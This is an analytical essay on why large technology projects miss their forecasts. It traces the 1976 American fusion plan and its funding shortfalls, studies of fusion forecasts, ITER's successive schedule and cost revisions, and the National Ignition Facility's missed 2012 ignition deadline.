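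Giving up on the larger wafer may have been the right decision. If SEMI's 8 percent was about right, $25 billion was a lot to pay for it, and the engineers and money were more useful for making transistors smaller. In January 2017 Hutcheson said 450 mm was probably dead for another five to ten years. Almost ten years later, the most advanced factories still use 300 mm wafers.

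## The 1976 American fusion plan and later fusion forecasts

Fusion researchers have repeatedly moved their forecast dates since the 1950s, as the forecasters of EUV lithography also did. According to *Starpower* (1987), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, American officials estimated in 1951 that it would take $1 million and three or four years to find out whether a magnetic field could hold a hot plasma. In 1958 Amasa Bishop, who had managed the programme, hoped for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two". Plasmas at the time reached about a million degrees, a hundredth of the temperature a reactor needs.

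Hopes rose again in 1968, when Soviet physicists announced that their tokamak had reached roughly ten times the temperature of earlier machines and roughly ten times their density multiplied by confinement time. The 1973 oil crisis then made Congress eager for new energy sources, and the American fusion budget grew more than tenfold between 1972 and 1979. In July 1976, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, published its plan for a demonstration reactor.

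### Five paths to a reactor

The planners, led by the physicist Stephen Dean, knew that other people would set the pace by deciding how badly the country needed fusion and how much to pay for it. So they wrote five plans, which they called Logics. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from fiscal 1978 to the start-up of the demonstration reactor.

| Logic | The planners' name for it | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
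| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Level of effort research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderately expanding, sequential | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Under Logic I, the government would fund basic research at an arbitrary level, and a practical fusion system "might never be built". Under Logic II, new projects would wait until money was available. Under Logic III, the reference path, they would start as soon as the science justified them. Under Logic V, the government would grant every reasonable request immediately.

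Logic II was slower than Logic III but would have cost more, because most of the money in both plans was for running the laboratories, and Logic II would have run them for seven more years. The planners' figures imply that Congress would have saved money by funding a reactor faster, up to the pace of Logic IV. That is true only if the same few machines would have been enough at any pace.

On a fast path, the programme has to commit to each machine with fewer results in hand, but a larger budget also lets it try more things at once. The planners did not claim that the paths were equally risky, but they wrote that it was "not possible to quantify the net change in risk", so they gave no probability for any of the five dates.

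### The planned machines

Logic III called for four other large machines before the demonstration reactor. TFTR was already under way at Princeton in 1976. Its cost below includes expected inflation, while the other costs are in 1978 dollars.

| Machine | Construction starts | Operation starts | Cost (millions) | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFTR | Under way | 1981 | $228 | Release energy from deuterium and tritium |
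| Prototype or ignition test reactor | 1979 | 1985 | $400 | Test a reactor-sized plasma |
| Engineering test reactor | 1982 | 1988 | $500 | Test materials and components |
| Experimental power reactor | 1985 | 1991 | $800 | Produce net electricity reliably |
| Demonstration reactor | 1991 | 1998 | $1,200 | Show that fusion can compete commercially |

In 1979 the programme was to rate the physics and the engineering of tokamaks separately as good, fair or poor. The reference dates assumed middling results. If the results were better, the programme would skip the prototype and could have a demonstration reactor by 1995. If they were worse, it would first build another large experiment using ordinary hydrogen, which would delay the demonstration reactor to 2005. If they were poor enough, the planners would reconsider in 1982.

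The planners also included other designs, mainly the magnetic mirror, a straight chamber with stronger fields at both ends that turn particles back. They scheduled a separate assessment of mirrors for 1982 and estimated that mirrors could lead to a demonstration reactor in 2004, and other designs to one in 2007. They listed 21 things that any reactor design depended on, from superconducting magnets to plant maintenance, and scheduled four levels of test for each, the last at full scale.

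The schedule left very little time to learn from one machine before starting the next. The 1979 assessment came two years before TFTR was due to start running. Construction of the experimental power reactor was to begin in 1985, the year the prototype was due to start up, and construction of the demonstration reactor in 1991, the year the experimental power reactor was due to start up. The programme could meet its 1998 date only if no machine produced results that forced a major change in the next one.

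### From law to budget cut

Congress endorsed the goal in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which President Carter signed on October 7. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes the Act as a call for a 20-year, $20 billion effort leading to a demonstration plant around the end of the century. The Act recommended doubling the fusion budget, adjusted for inflation, within seven years, but did not provide the money. Seven years later, the inflation-adjusted budget was a little more than half of what it had been.

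Under President Reagan, the government left the development of new energy technologies to private companies and paid only for long-term research. Fusion suffered less than solar power or energy conservation because it was still at the research stage. But in 1983 the Department of Energy ruled out federal funding for a demonstration plant, the plan's final milestone, and no company had offered to pay for one.

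By 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment expected a prototype commercial reactor to take at least three more decades of research and development. It thought researchers would need at least 20 years just to find out whether building one was possible or desirable. It also reported that the programme could not afford to finish and operate some of its facilities. The most expensive example was MFTF-B, a giant magnetic mirror in California, which the Department of Energy shut down in 1986, as soon as it was complete.

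In September 1990, the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990) proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040, and called the goal "reasonable and attainable". This schedule was also conditional. According to Dean, the committee assumed that the budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996, and that the country would build a new tokamak in the early 1990s to reach ignition, the point at which the plasma keeps itself hot. Neither happened. The committee had warned that without the first increases fusion would remain "only a research effort". By the end of 2025, no demonstration plant existed.

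Congress instead cut the budget from $365 million in fiscal 1995 to $244 million in fiscal 1996 and $225 million the year after. It told the department to concentrate on the underlying science rather than a development schedule. The department's advisers responded with FEAC's *A Restructured Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996), which set no target date for a demonstration plant. TFTR closed in 1997, and the United States left ITER, the international reactor project, in 1998. Fusion also moved from the energy part of the federal budget to the science part. In 1999 the White House official who examined the fusion budget told researchers that he would judge them by the quality of their science, as he did high-energy physics.

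### Actual budgets and the Logics

Fusion budgets grew in nominal dollars until 1984, but high inflation had been reducing their purchasing power since 1977. The table converts them to 1978 dollars using the Department of Energy's price index for fusion operating costs. All figures are in millions.

| Fiscal year | Budget in that year's dollars | Budget in 1978 dollars | Logic II | Logic III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
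| 1978 | 332 | 332 | 303 | 410 |
| 1980 | 350 | 294 | 329 | 528 |
| 1982 | 451 | 290 | 403 | 755 |
| 1984 | 468 | 259 | 413 | 648 |
| 1986 | 362 | 178 | 506 | 794 |
| 1987 | 341 | 161 | 573 | 835 |
| Total, 1978 to 1987 | 3,945 | 2,633 | 4,008 | 6,449 |

For the first two years, the programme received slightly more than Logic II required. From 1980 it received less than Logic II, the cheapest path to a reactor, which left only Logic I, under which fusion might never arrive. Over the decade it received about two-thirds of the money for Logic II and two-fifths of the money for Logic III. Adjusting for consumer prices, which rose more slowly than the department's index, makes the shortfall somewhat smaller, but the 1984 budget still comes to only about $294 million in 1978 dollars. The 1996 budget was worth about $100 million in 1978 dollars, when Logic III would have needed $852 million. The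 Human Genome Project's shortfall was much smaller, about a fifth in fiscal 1993.

### Is fusion late only because it was underfunded?

Many fusion researchers blame the delay on inadequate funding. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded the company Terra Fusion, does so in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, published in May 2026. He says that people who left the field when funding was short often did not come back, and took their practical experience with them. Dean thinks that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the United States had built the tokamak that the 1990 plan called for. Both men have a stake in the argument, but the budget figures support it.

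The same is true of the technical record up to the 1990s. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the cuts came because the public had stopped worrying about energy, not because of poor results or a more pessimistic view of the physics. Between the 1950s and 1986, the best product of density and confinement time rose about 10,000-fold and the best temperature about 200-fold. TFTR set its records for the two in different kinds of shot, so multiplying these gains would overstate the rise in the triple product, though that rise was still very large.

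The timing of the end of progress also fits the argument. TFTR, Europe's JET and Japan's JT-60 all grew out of concern about energy in the 1970s, and they kept improving through the 1980s and into the 1990s while American budgets shrank. The United States built no larger tokamak after TFTR, and the tokamak record for triple product still dates from 1996. Physicists can improve a machine for years, but they eventually need a bigger or stronger one.

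TFTR is also the best evidence against the claim that only money was missing, because it was the only machine in the sequence that the government paid for. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, about a year and a half late, which gives a slip ratio of 1.3. It exceeded the confinement target in the 1976 plan. Programme leaders had also wanted it to reach breakeven, and in 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment still thought this highly probable. Experiments with a full mix of deuterium and tritium did not begin until December 1993, and the best of them released about a quarter as much energy as the heaters delivered. No magnetic machine has reached breakeven since. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, put JET's 1997 record at 0.63, where breakeven is 1.

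Nobody in 1976 could have calculated that result. Ions in tokamaks then typically reached 6 to 17 million degrees, and the planners had to extrapolate to more than 100 million. They admitted that theory predicted heat would escape in a significantly different way at temperatures that experiments were only beginning to explore. Around 1980 physicists found that strong heating makes a tokamak lose its heat faster. A German team discovered a partial remedy in 1982, largely by accident. In 1987 physicists still had no proven theory of how confinement changes with a tokamak's size, magnetic field or current, so designers relied on formulas fitted to earlier machines.

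The materials were even less certain. The planners assigned one group to "develop (or invent)" materials that could survive next to the plasma at an acceptable cost. Fifty years later Arianna Gleason, a deputy director at the SLAC laboratory in California, told Gizmodo that materials were the biggest obstacle to fusion. She also pointed out that a commercial plant must breed and recycle its own tritium at rates nobody has demonstrated. More money would have paid for earlier materials tests, but nobody knows whether they would have succeeded.

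Some of the delay came from experts who advised waiting. In 1978 an outside panel told the department not to build a successor to TFTR until there was a convincing case that tokamaks could become attractive power plants. Another panel, reviewing the department's 1983 schedule, found that construction of the engineering test reactor would begin before the necessary technology was ready. The Energy Research Advisory Board (1986) warned that settling on the conventional tokamak too early might delay a commercially attractive reactor. These experts still supported fusion, and the 1978 panel praised the programme and recommended no cuts.

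People who blame underfunding also tend to leave out spending outside the United States. At the exchange rates of the time, the American, European and Japanese programmes together spent about $4.3 billion in 1978 dollars from 1980 to 1986. That was well above Logic II and nearly as much as the aggressive path, Logic III, which required $4.8 billion for those years and was meant to work without help from abroad. But the three programmes spent much of the money on three large tokamaks of the same generation, whereas Logic III would have funded one and then its successor. The comparison makes it hard to blame the total amount of money, but the way governments divided it could still be at fault.

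The lack of funding for Logic III is enough to explain why there was no demonstration reactor in 1998, but it does not show that full funding would have produced one. If every stage had slipped as TFTR did, the reactor would have started around 2004. Even that date is probably too optimistic, because TFTR was the easiest machine in the sequence, and a prototype designed before its results were in might well have needed rebuilding. A reasonable guess is that full funding would have brought a burning plasma, one heated mostly by its own fusion reactions, decades earlier and exposed the materials and tritium problems much sooner. Because the plan was never carried out, it is impossible to infer whether engineers would then have solved those problems in time, or at a price that utilities would pay.

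### Is fusion always thirty years away?

American forecasts put fusion further away over time, whereas the old joke says it is always thirty years away (or twenty or fifty, in other versions). The date Bishop hoped for in 1958 was 10 to 20 years away, and the reference date of 1976 was 22 years away. By 1987 the estimate was at least 30 years, and in 1990 the new target was 35 years away.

In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) draws on 60 years in plasma physics to suggest a different rule, that forecasts put the reactor as many years away as the research programmes are old. People told him it was 10 years away when the programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20. Counting from 1951, this rule fits the official plans fairly well up to 1990, when the programme was 39 years old. It fails after that, since hardly anyone in the 2020s has forecast a reactor 70 years away.

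*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) contains the largest collection of dated forecasts, drawn from 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. It found that the expected wait for a first plant was 19.3 years thirty years earlier, 28.3 years twenty years earlier, 27.8 years ten years earlier and 17.8 years at the time of the study.

These precise numbers are points on a curve that the researchers fitted to the forecasts, and the early part of the curve is based on almost no data. Only one of the forecasts they used for a demonstration plant dates from before 2000. It is a remark from 1989 that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", which may not be a forecast. They also counted at least a dozen repetitions of the joke as forecasts, reasoning that anyone who quotes it probably agrees with it. They treated Dean's account of the 1990 plan as a new forecast, so a target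 that was 35 years away when the committee set it appears as 20 years away in 2005.

Excluding the jokes, the backward-looking remarks and the figures that rely on the 1990 target leaves 33 of their 49 estimates. The table shows the average distance in years, with the number of estimates in brackets. Where a source gave a range, the average uses the midpoint.

| Published | First demonstration plant | First commercial plant |
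| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989–1998 | None left | 39 (4) |
| 2000–2012 | 30 (8) | 52 (5) |
| 2016–2022 | 19 (11) | 22 (5) |

The samples are tiny, and the mix of forecasters changes over time. Recent forecasts include more from private companies, which have to promise investors a result within a reasonable time. But the pattern that Takeda and colleagues found remains after the data are cleaned. The predicted wait for fusion grew until some time in the 2000s and has shrunk since. One textbook in the collection does fit the joke, because its authors promised electricity "within 30 years" in 2005 and again in the 2012 edition.

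Rafelski and Steinmetz plotted much the same forecasts, including some as recent as 2025, and drew the opposite conclusion. They put the year of each forecast on one axis and the predicted year of success on the other, then fitted straight lines. When fusion arrives, the two years will be the same. The lines approach that point so slowly that Rafelski and Steinmetz expect no conventional magnetic reactor in the foreseeable future.

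Both readings are possible because the predicted time to fusion can shrink even while the predicted date slips. If a schedule holds, the time remaining shrinks by one year every year. In the straight lines that Takeda and colleagues fitted, it shrinks by only a quarter of a year per year for a demonstration plant and less than half a year for a commercial one. If extended, the lines reach zero around 2100. But neither line is statistically significant, so they are a poor basis for optimism or pessimism. The two sides also have opposing interests. Takeda co-founded a fusion engineering company, while Rafelski and Steinmetz favour rival approaches and consider ITER an obstacle to them.

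The expected date for fusion has moved back much more slowly in recent forecasts. Between Bishop's hope in 1958 and the committee's target in 1990, it moved back by about 50 years in 32. In the cleaned collection, the average date for a demonstration plant moved only from about 2037 in the forecasts of 2000–2012 to about 2040 in those of 2016–2022, although a date can look steady for a long time while it is still far off. Some experts already expect the date to slip. According to heise online's *Nuclear fusion*, specialists from Germany's science academies think commercial fusion power is at least another 20 years away, and most of them consider the 10 to 15 years that some start-ups promise unrealistic.

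## ITER's successive schedules

The American plan of 1976 put four large machines between the experiments of its day and a demonstration reactor. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, is supposed to be the only machine in between. Its seven members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, Japan, China, South Korea and India. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) describes a machine nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing tokamaks. Its main goal is a Q of at least 10, with 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds, though it will not generate electricity. Helium from the fusion reactions would heat the plasma with 100 of the 500 megawatts, twice as much as the heaters supply. No tokamak has yet produced such a burning plasma, which is heated mainly by its own fusion reactions.

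### From a design with no date to 2039

Government leaders proposed the ITER collaboration in 1985. By 1998 the designers had designed a 1.5-gigawatt machine that could reach ignition, and *ITER Overview*, by Shimomura, Aymar and colleagues, described it as ready for a construction decision. The members could not fund it, so they asked for a machine at about half the cost. The new design no longer had to reach ignition, but it was not supposed to rule it out.

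The smaller machine is the one now under construction. In 2001, the ITER Council's *Final Report of the ITER Engineering Design Activities* allowed ten years from the start of licensing to the first hydrogen plasma, if licensing took no more than two years. It gave no calendar dates because the members had not yet chosen a site. Their agreement to build ITER took effect in October 2007.

The costs below are the announced figures, in the prices of different years.

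| Date set | First operation | Deuterium–tritium operation | Cost | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 design | No date | No date | Full original target | – |
| 2001 design | Ten years after licensing starts | No date | About half the 1998 design | Members could not pay for the larger machine |
| Schedule before 2010 | 2018 | 2026 | About €5.4 billion | Site chosen, agreement in force |
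| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 | About €15 billion | Revised design and estimates |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | €4.6 billion more | Important parts not ready |
| 2024 (proposed) | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more | Defects, late parts, regulation, the pandemic, optimistic planning |

ITER's original target date is a little uncertain. In 2009 Ikeda, then ITER's director-general, gave 2018 as the date for first plasma, and World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* also treats 2018 and 2026 as the original dates. But the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* mentions an earlier projection that construction would finish in 2016. The 2010 dates are in Griffith (2010), *Approved! Council gives project green light to proceed*, an article on ITER's website.

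### What counts as first operation

In 2010 ITER's planners treated the first plasma as the end of construction. By 2016 it had become a brief hydrogen test at less than 1 percent of the full plasma current, to be run before the machine had its divertor, the part that absorbs the most intense heat. Four more stages of assembly and operation were to follow. The 2024 plan drops this test and sets a date for the start of 27 months of research operations, when the divertor and other protective parts will be in place.

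The nine years between December 2025 and 2034 therefore separate two different events. ITER prefers to compare later milestones. The 2024 plan delayed full magnet energy by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and deuterium–tritium operation by four, from 2035 to 2039.

In 2024, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, told reporters that first plasma had been "really rather symbolic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. This is a reasonable view, and deuterium–tritium operation is the best milestone to follow through all the baselines. But ITER gave first plasma more importance in 2016, when its headline announcing the December 2025 date for first plasma described the new schedule as "focused on First Plasma" (ITER, 2016).

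The result physicists are waiting for is 500 megawatts sustained for 400 seconds. Before construction started, the U.S. National Academies reported that ITER aimed to achieve this by 2024, but on the current plan it cannot happen before 2039. *The ITER Project* (Becoulet, 2024) splits deuterium–tritium operation into two phases. The first is meant to reach a Q of 10 while exposing the machine to only about 1 percent of the neutrons it must eventually withstand, so that the French regulator can see measurements before agreeing to the rest.

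### Seven suppliers and an unfinished design

The members provide about 90 percent of the machine as finished parts instead of money. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025), they divided the manufacturing based on each member's interests and its technical and industrial capacity. This lets each member spend most of its contribution at home and gives its companies experience with fusion technology. It also means the ITER Organization, which must assemble the machine, does not employ most of the people making the parts.

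The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma, shows how this affected the schedule. It has nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres high, with tolerances of a few millimetres. It can't hold a vacuum until all nine are in place, so first plasma has to wait for the slowest supplier. Europe was originally to make seven sectors and South Korea two, but in 2016 two of Europe's went to Korea. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) records that Korea delivered its first sector in 2020 and its last in November 2024. Europe's fifth and last arrived in the autumn of 2026, 16 years after the work began. The first sector therefore reached France after the November 2019 date for first plasma, and the last arrived after the December 2025 date.

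The manufacturers also started without a finished design. In 1998 the designers had reported that all outstanding issues were resolved except for adaptations to the site. After a redesign, *New Status of ITER Project* (Motojima, 2010) stated that the schedule depended on completing the design of the magnets, the vacuum vessel and the parts inside it. By then workers were pouring concrete, and the members had signed agreements covering about 60 percent of the value of the parts. When several countries are making parts that must fit together, every design change requires another negotiation.

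### Defects, the regulator and the pandemic

Some of the delivered parts were faulty. The first vessel sectors were misshapen along the edges where they had to be welded together. Corrosion had also damaged cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which keep the vessel's heat away from magnets cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero. ITER's annual report for 2023 called the repairs essential for restarting work on the sectors, which resumed in September 2024 according to Nuclear Engineering International.

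In early 2022 the French Nuclear Safety Authority temporarily halted assembly because of concerns about radiation shielding, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The regulator has also saved the project some time by agreeing to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, as ITER (2026) reported in June.

The pandemic closed factories, delayed shipping and made it harder to inspect parts, but it probably explains only a small part of the delay. ITER had already said in October 2020, about seven months into the pandemic, that it could not meet the 2025 date. Fusion for Energy, the agency responsible for the EU's contribution, puts the effect of supply problems from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine at €246 million (in 2008 prices), while its total bill is over €25 billion.

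The choice of dates was a more persistent cause of delay. Motojima describes November 2019 as the "early finish" and gives July 2021 as the late one. The Council adopted the early date and asked whether deuterium–tritium operation could start a year sooner than planned. In 2016 an independent review called December 2025 the earliest possible date. Kramer (2016), in *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*, quotes the review's warning that the estimates included no contingencies and could not "yet be considered to be reliable". The Council adopted December 2025 less than two months later. Both baselines therefore left almost no room for late or defective parts in a machine nobody had built before. In its own account of the delay, ITER admits to overly optimistic planning and to quality problems in its "project culture".

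### What it costs

Nobody can give a reliable total for ITER's cost, because each member pays its own manufacturers in its own currency and need not tell the others what a part cost. Holtkamp (2009) put construction at about €5.4 billion in December 2009. In July 2010, *ITER Council Approves New Project Baseline; Names New Director* (2010) reported that the estimate had roughly doubled to about €15 billion. That is nearly three times Holtkamp's figure, perhaps because the two sources use the prices of different years.

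Europe's share is easier to follow because auditors publish it. Europe pays about 45 percent of construction costs, and the other six members pay about 9 percent each. In 2010 Europe planned to contribute €6.6 billion. At the end of 2023 Fusion for Energy expected to spend €21.2 billion, and a year later it expected to spend €25.8 billion. The Court of Auditors attributes most of the increase in that year to the 2024 baseline. Inflation accounts for some of the rise since 2010. Europe's expected spending alone now exceeds the €22 billion that some news reports still give for the whole project.

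The auditors also point to legal deadlines. A French decree requires ITER to be in operation before April 2037, about three years after the planned start in 2034, unless France grants an extension. The members' agreement expires in 2042, three years after deuterium–tritium operation is due to begin, but the new plan runs to 2059. The Council can extend the agreement by ten years, to 2052, which is still seven years before the plan ends. The Council let the project work to the 2024 baseline but had not formally approved that baseline when the auditors reported in the autumn of 2025.

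### Six months early and fifteen years late

Crews lowered the sixth of nine sector modules into the reactor pit on July 28, 2026. Each module consists of a vessel sector, two magnet coils and thermal shields, and weighs nearly 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) puts the installation almost six months ahead of schedule. The seventh followed on November 25 and 26. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that it had to fit between two modules already in place, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side. ITER expects to install the last two by early spring 2027, while Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) gives the second quarter of that year.

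The 2024 baseline schedules the ninth module for installation in December 2027, according to Mugglehead, so it should be at least six months early. The module was supposed to help contain the first plasma, but it will be installed more than a year after the first-plasma date in the 2016 baseline and more than seven years after the one in the 2010 baseline.

The next table shows the same calculation for the whole machine, assuming ITER keeps to its current dates of 2034 and 2039. Where a date is only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year.

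| Baseline | Years planned to first operation | Slip ratio | Years planned to deuterium–tritium | Slip ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 16.6 | 1.7 |
| 2016 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 18.6 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 |

Each re-baselining resets the ratio to 1.0, even if construction has not sped up. The 2010, 2016 and 2024 schedules all put first operation nine or ten years away, and the 2001 design had also allowed ten years. The expected wait for deuterium–tritium operation did shorten between 2016 and 2024, but by less than four years over a period of almost eight.

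ITER's official statements could be accurate and still give the wrong impression, because they depended on which schedule was used as the baseline. In November 2016, ITER announced that the project had met all 19 of that year's milestones on time and on budget (ITER, 2016). A year later, the Council praised its "strict adherence to the overall project schedule" (Dalton, *ITER Remains On Target For Full-Power Operation In 2035*, 2017). In November 2018, the European auditors described the project as 15 years late (Research Professional News, *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns*, 2018). The Council was counting from 2016, while the auditors were counting from the earlier plan. Two years later, ITER gave up on the 2025 date.

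That history is a reason to be careful with the current good news. ITER (2025) reported a schedule performance index above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025. The index is the value of the work completed divided by the value of the work planned for completion by then, so it depends on how demanding the baseline is.

The evidence is still better than it was in 2016. All the large parts for the machine's core are now on site, so late deliveries of them can no longer delay assembly of the vessel. ITER's *Sector module lift* describes how the crews have also got faster with practice, sooner than their managers expected. But the next job is new to them. *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (Hochwarth, 2026) explains that twelve robots must weld the nine sectors into one vessel without distorting the steel ring. Delays in welding could easily use up half a year gained on lifting.

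### Does the delay say anything about fusion?

ITER has never contained a plasma, so its record can't show whether a tokamak can reach a Q of 10. The main causes of delay, including badly shaped steel, corroded pipes and the use of seven separate suppliers, could affect any large machine that several governments build together. None was a discovery that plasma behaves worse than the designers had assumed.

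ITER's construction problems stem partly from the physics. The machine is so large because, with the magnets available to its designers, a tokamak needed a big plasma to hold its heat long enough. It needs thick shielding, remote-controlled maintenance and a nuclear licence because the fusion reactions produce neutrons. Plasma physics also affected the 2024 plan, which changed the inner wall from beryllium to tungsten. Tungsten is more relevant to future power plants, but the change requires 48 more gyrotrons, the microwave sources that heat the plasma. A fusion design without these demands could avoid some of ITER's delays, but one that shares them will probably meet similar problems even with a single owner.

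The delay has also left open some questions about how a plasma of this size will perform. According to the 2001 design report, only experiments at ITER's scale could settle them. The designers had expected to begin those experiments in the 2010s or 2020s. Until someone runs them, ITER's schedule is good evidence about building a first machine of this kind through an international partnership, but very weak evidence about whether the machine will work.

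## The National Ignition Facility's missed 2012 deadline

Unlike ITER's designers, physicists at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the laser laboratory in California, could start testing their predictions soon after the laser's completion in March 2009. The predictions were badly wrong. The laser went on to exceed its specification, but the fuel did not ignite by the September 2012 deadline, and the physicists needed ten more years to get more energy out of a target than the laser delivered to it.

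### Laser fusion and the meaning of ignition

NIF's 192 laser beams enter a gold cylinder smaller than a dime, called a hohlraum, and heat its inner wall until it gives off X-rays. The cylinder holds a peppercorn-sized capsule lined with frozen deuterium and tritium fuel. The X-rays heat the capsule's shell, the ablator, so fast that its surface blows off like rocket exhaust and drives the rest inward, squeezing and heating the fuel until it fuses. The fusion lasts about 10 trillionths of a second. If helium from the first reactions heats the surrounding fuel faster than the fuel loses heat, the burn spreads and energy output rises steeply.

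The programme's founding document, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Campaign Execution Plan* (2005), defines ignition as scientific breakeven, a Q of at least 1. *NIF Ignition* (Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues, 2005) counts only the laser energy that the target absorbs, rather than all that reaches it, which makes the test slightly easier. Hurricane (2023), the chief scientist of Livermore's laser-fusion programme, uses "ignition" to mean the point at which self-heating runs away, which he dates to August 2021, sixteen months before Q passed 1.

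### A date that depended on simulations

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, set up the National Ignition Campaign in June 2005, while the laser was still under construction. Congress had called for ignition by fiscal 2010. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors, the campaign was to cost $1.6 billion and finish by September 2011. By August 2008 the managers had raised the cost to just over $2 billion, moved the end date to September 2012 and added the task of igniting targets repeatedly and reliably. The NNSA's head never approved the new baseline in writing, although the agency's rules required it.

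The plan's highest-level milestone was only to begin ignition experiments between July and September 2010. The campaign met it that September, but GAO and Congress treated the end of the campaign as the deadline for achieving ignition.

The planners chose a target that computer simulations predicted would ignite with 1 megajoule (MJ) of laser energy, a little more than half of the 1.8 MJ that NIF was designed to deliver. They wanted to check the simulations against experiments at existing laboratories "to the extent possible", but the main laser available for this, OMEGA in Rochester, delivered less than a fiftieth of NIF's full energy. Underground nuclear tests of fusion targets had convinced physicists that a high gain was possible in principle, but nobody had achieved fusion burn in a laboratory.

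Simple models had misled laser-fusion researchers before. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Nuclear Fusion* (2026), Kim Budil, the director of the Livermore laboratory, recalls that the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls predicted in the 1960s that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. The first shot to reach breakeven used about 2 million joules.

### The reviewers who doubted the date

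Hammer and Bildsten led a review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. In June 2005, the month the campaign began, they judged that success in 2010 was possible but unlikely. At 1 MJ, small unfavourable changes in a few calculated quantities would prevent ignition. The reviewers also expected unforeseen problems and thought it extremely difficult to predict how many experiments or how much time the work would take.

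JASON reviewed the campaign again in 2009 and reached the same conclusion about 2010. In April 2010, GAO found that independent experts still thought the first ignition attempt was unlikely to succeed. GAO noted that nobody had yet used NIF to test how the imploding capsule would behave under ignition-like conditions.

The campaign was slow to use this kind of advice. JASON had recommended a standing committee of outside experts in 2005, but Livermore took four years to form one. GAO complained that the committee reported to Livermore's director, which could discourage candour, although JASON had proposed that the director appoint it.

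The doubters were right that the facility would miss its 2012 deadline, but they did not foresee a ten-year delay. In the summer of 2012, several members of another review panel were still optimistic that it would achieve ignition within a few years.

### How far the shots fell short

In September 2011 NIF reported a record yield of 6 × 10¹⁴ neutrons, according to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (2011). Each fusion reaction releases one neutron and 2.81 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the energy released was:

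6 × 10¹⁴ × 2.81 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 1,700 joules

That is about a thousandth of the 1.6 MJ that the laser delivered in its most powerful shots at the time. The best yields were only 20 percent of what the simulations predicted, even after physicists had adjusted them to make up for known deficiencies.

Officials nevertheless said the campaign had reached a tenth of what ignition required. They were using an index that combined the neutron yield with how densely the fuel was compressed, scaled so that a target releasing 1 MJ would score 1, and the best score was 0.1. Because self-heating makes the yield rise so steeply near ignition, a tenfold increase in the index meant releasing several hundred times more energy. Both descriptions were accurate, but the one based on the index made the goal sound much closer.

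*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) explains that less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than the simulations had predicted, so the capsule imploded too slowly. To match the measurements, modellers had to correct the simulated X-rays by up to 60 percent. They later reduced this correction to about 20 percent by improving their description of the shell material.

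Driving the implosion harder caused another problem. When a light material pushes on a denser one, small bumps at the boundary grow into fingers. In NIF's capsules, these fingers carried shell material into the fuel and cooled it. The design called for an implosion speed of 370 kilometres a second, but above about 300 the mixing became so bad that the yield fell sharply. The designers had expected mixing to become a problem only after the shell had burned down to 0.28 milligrams, but it began when 0.40 milligrams were left.

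The fuel also compressed unevenly, with more of it at the poles than elsewhere. One suspected cause was the 10-micrometre-wide tube used to fill the capsule. The fuel reached 85 percent of the required density per unit area but only a third to a half of the required pressure.

These errors also made it harder to decide what to try next, since physicists could run only a few full experiments and relied on simulations to choose them. *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012) records only 37 implosions with frozen fuel by the end of 2012. Christopher Deeney of the NNSA admitted in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) that the campaign's schedule had assumed the simulations would be a good guide to ignition.

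### The ten years after the deadline

The biggest early improvement came from changing the laser pulse, which starts with a weak section called the foot. Hurricane's team made the foot stronger, which heated the fuel early and made it harder to compress, but the fingers grew less. The yield rose about tenfold, and for the first time the fuel released more energy than it had absorbed. Laser Focus World's *Assessing progress on laser fusion* put the yield at only about a hundredth of the laser energy.

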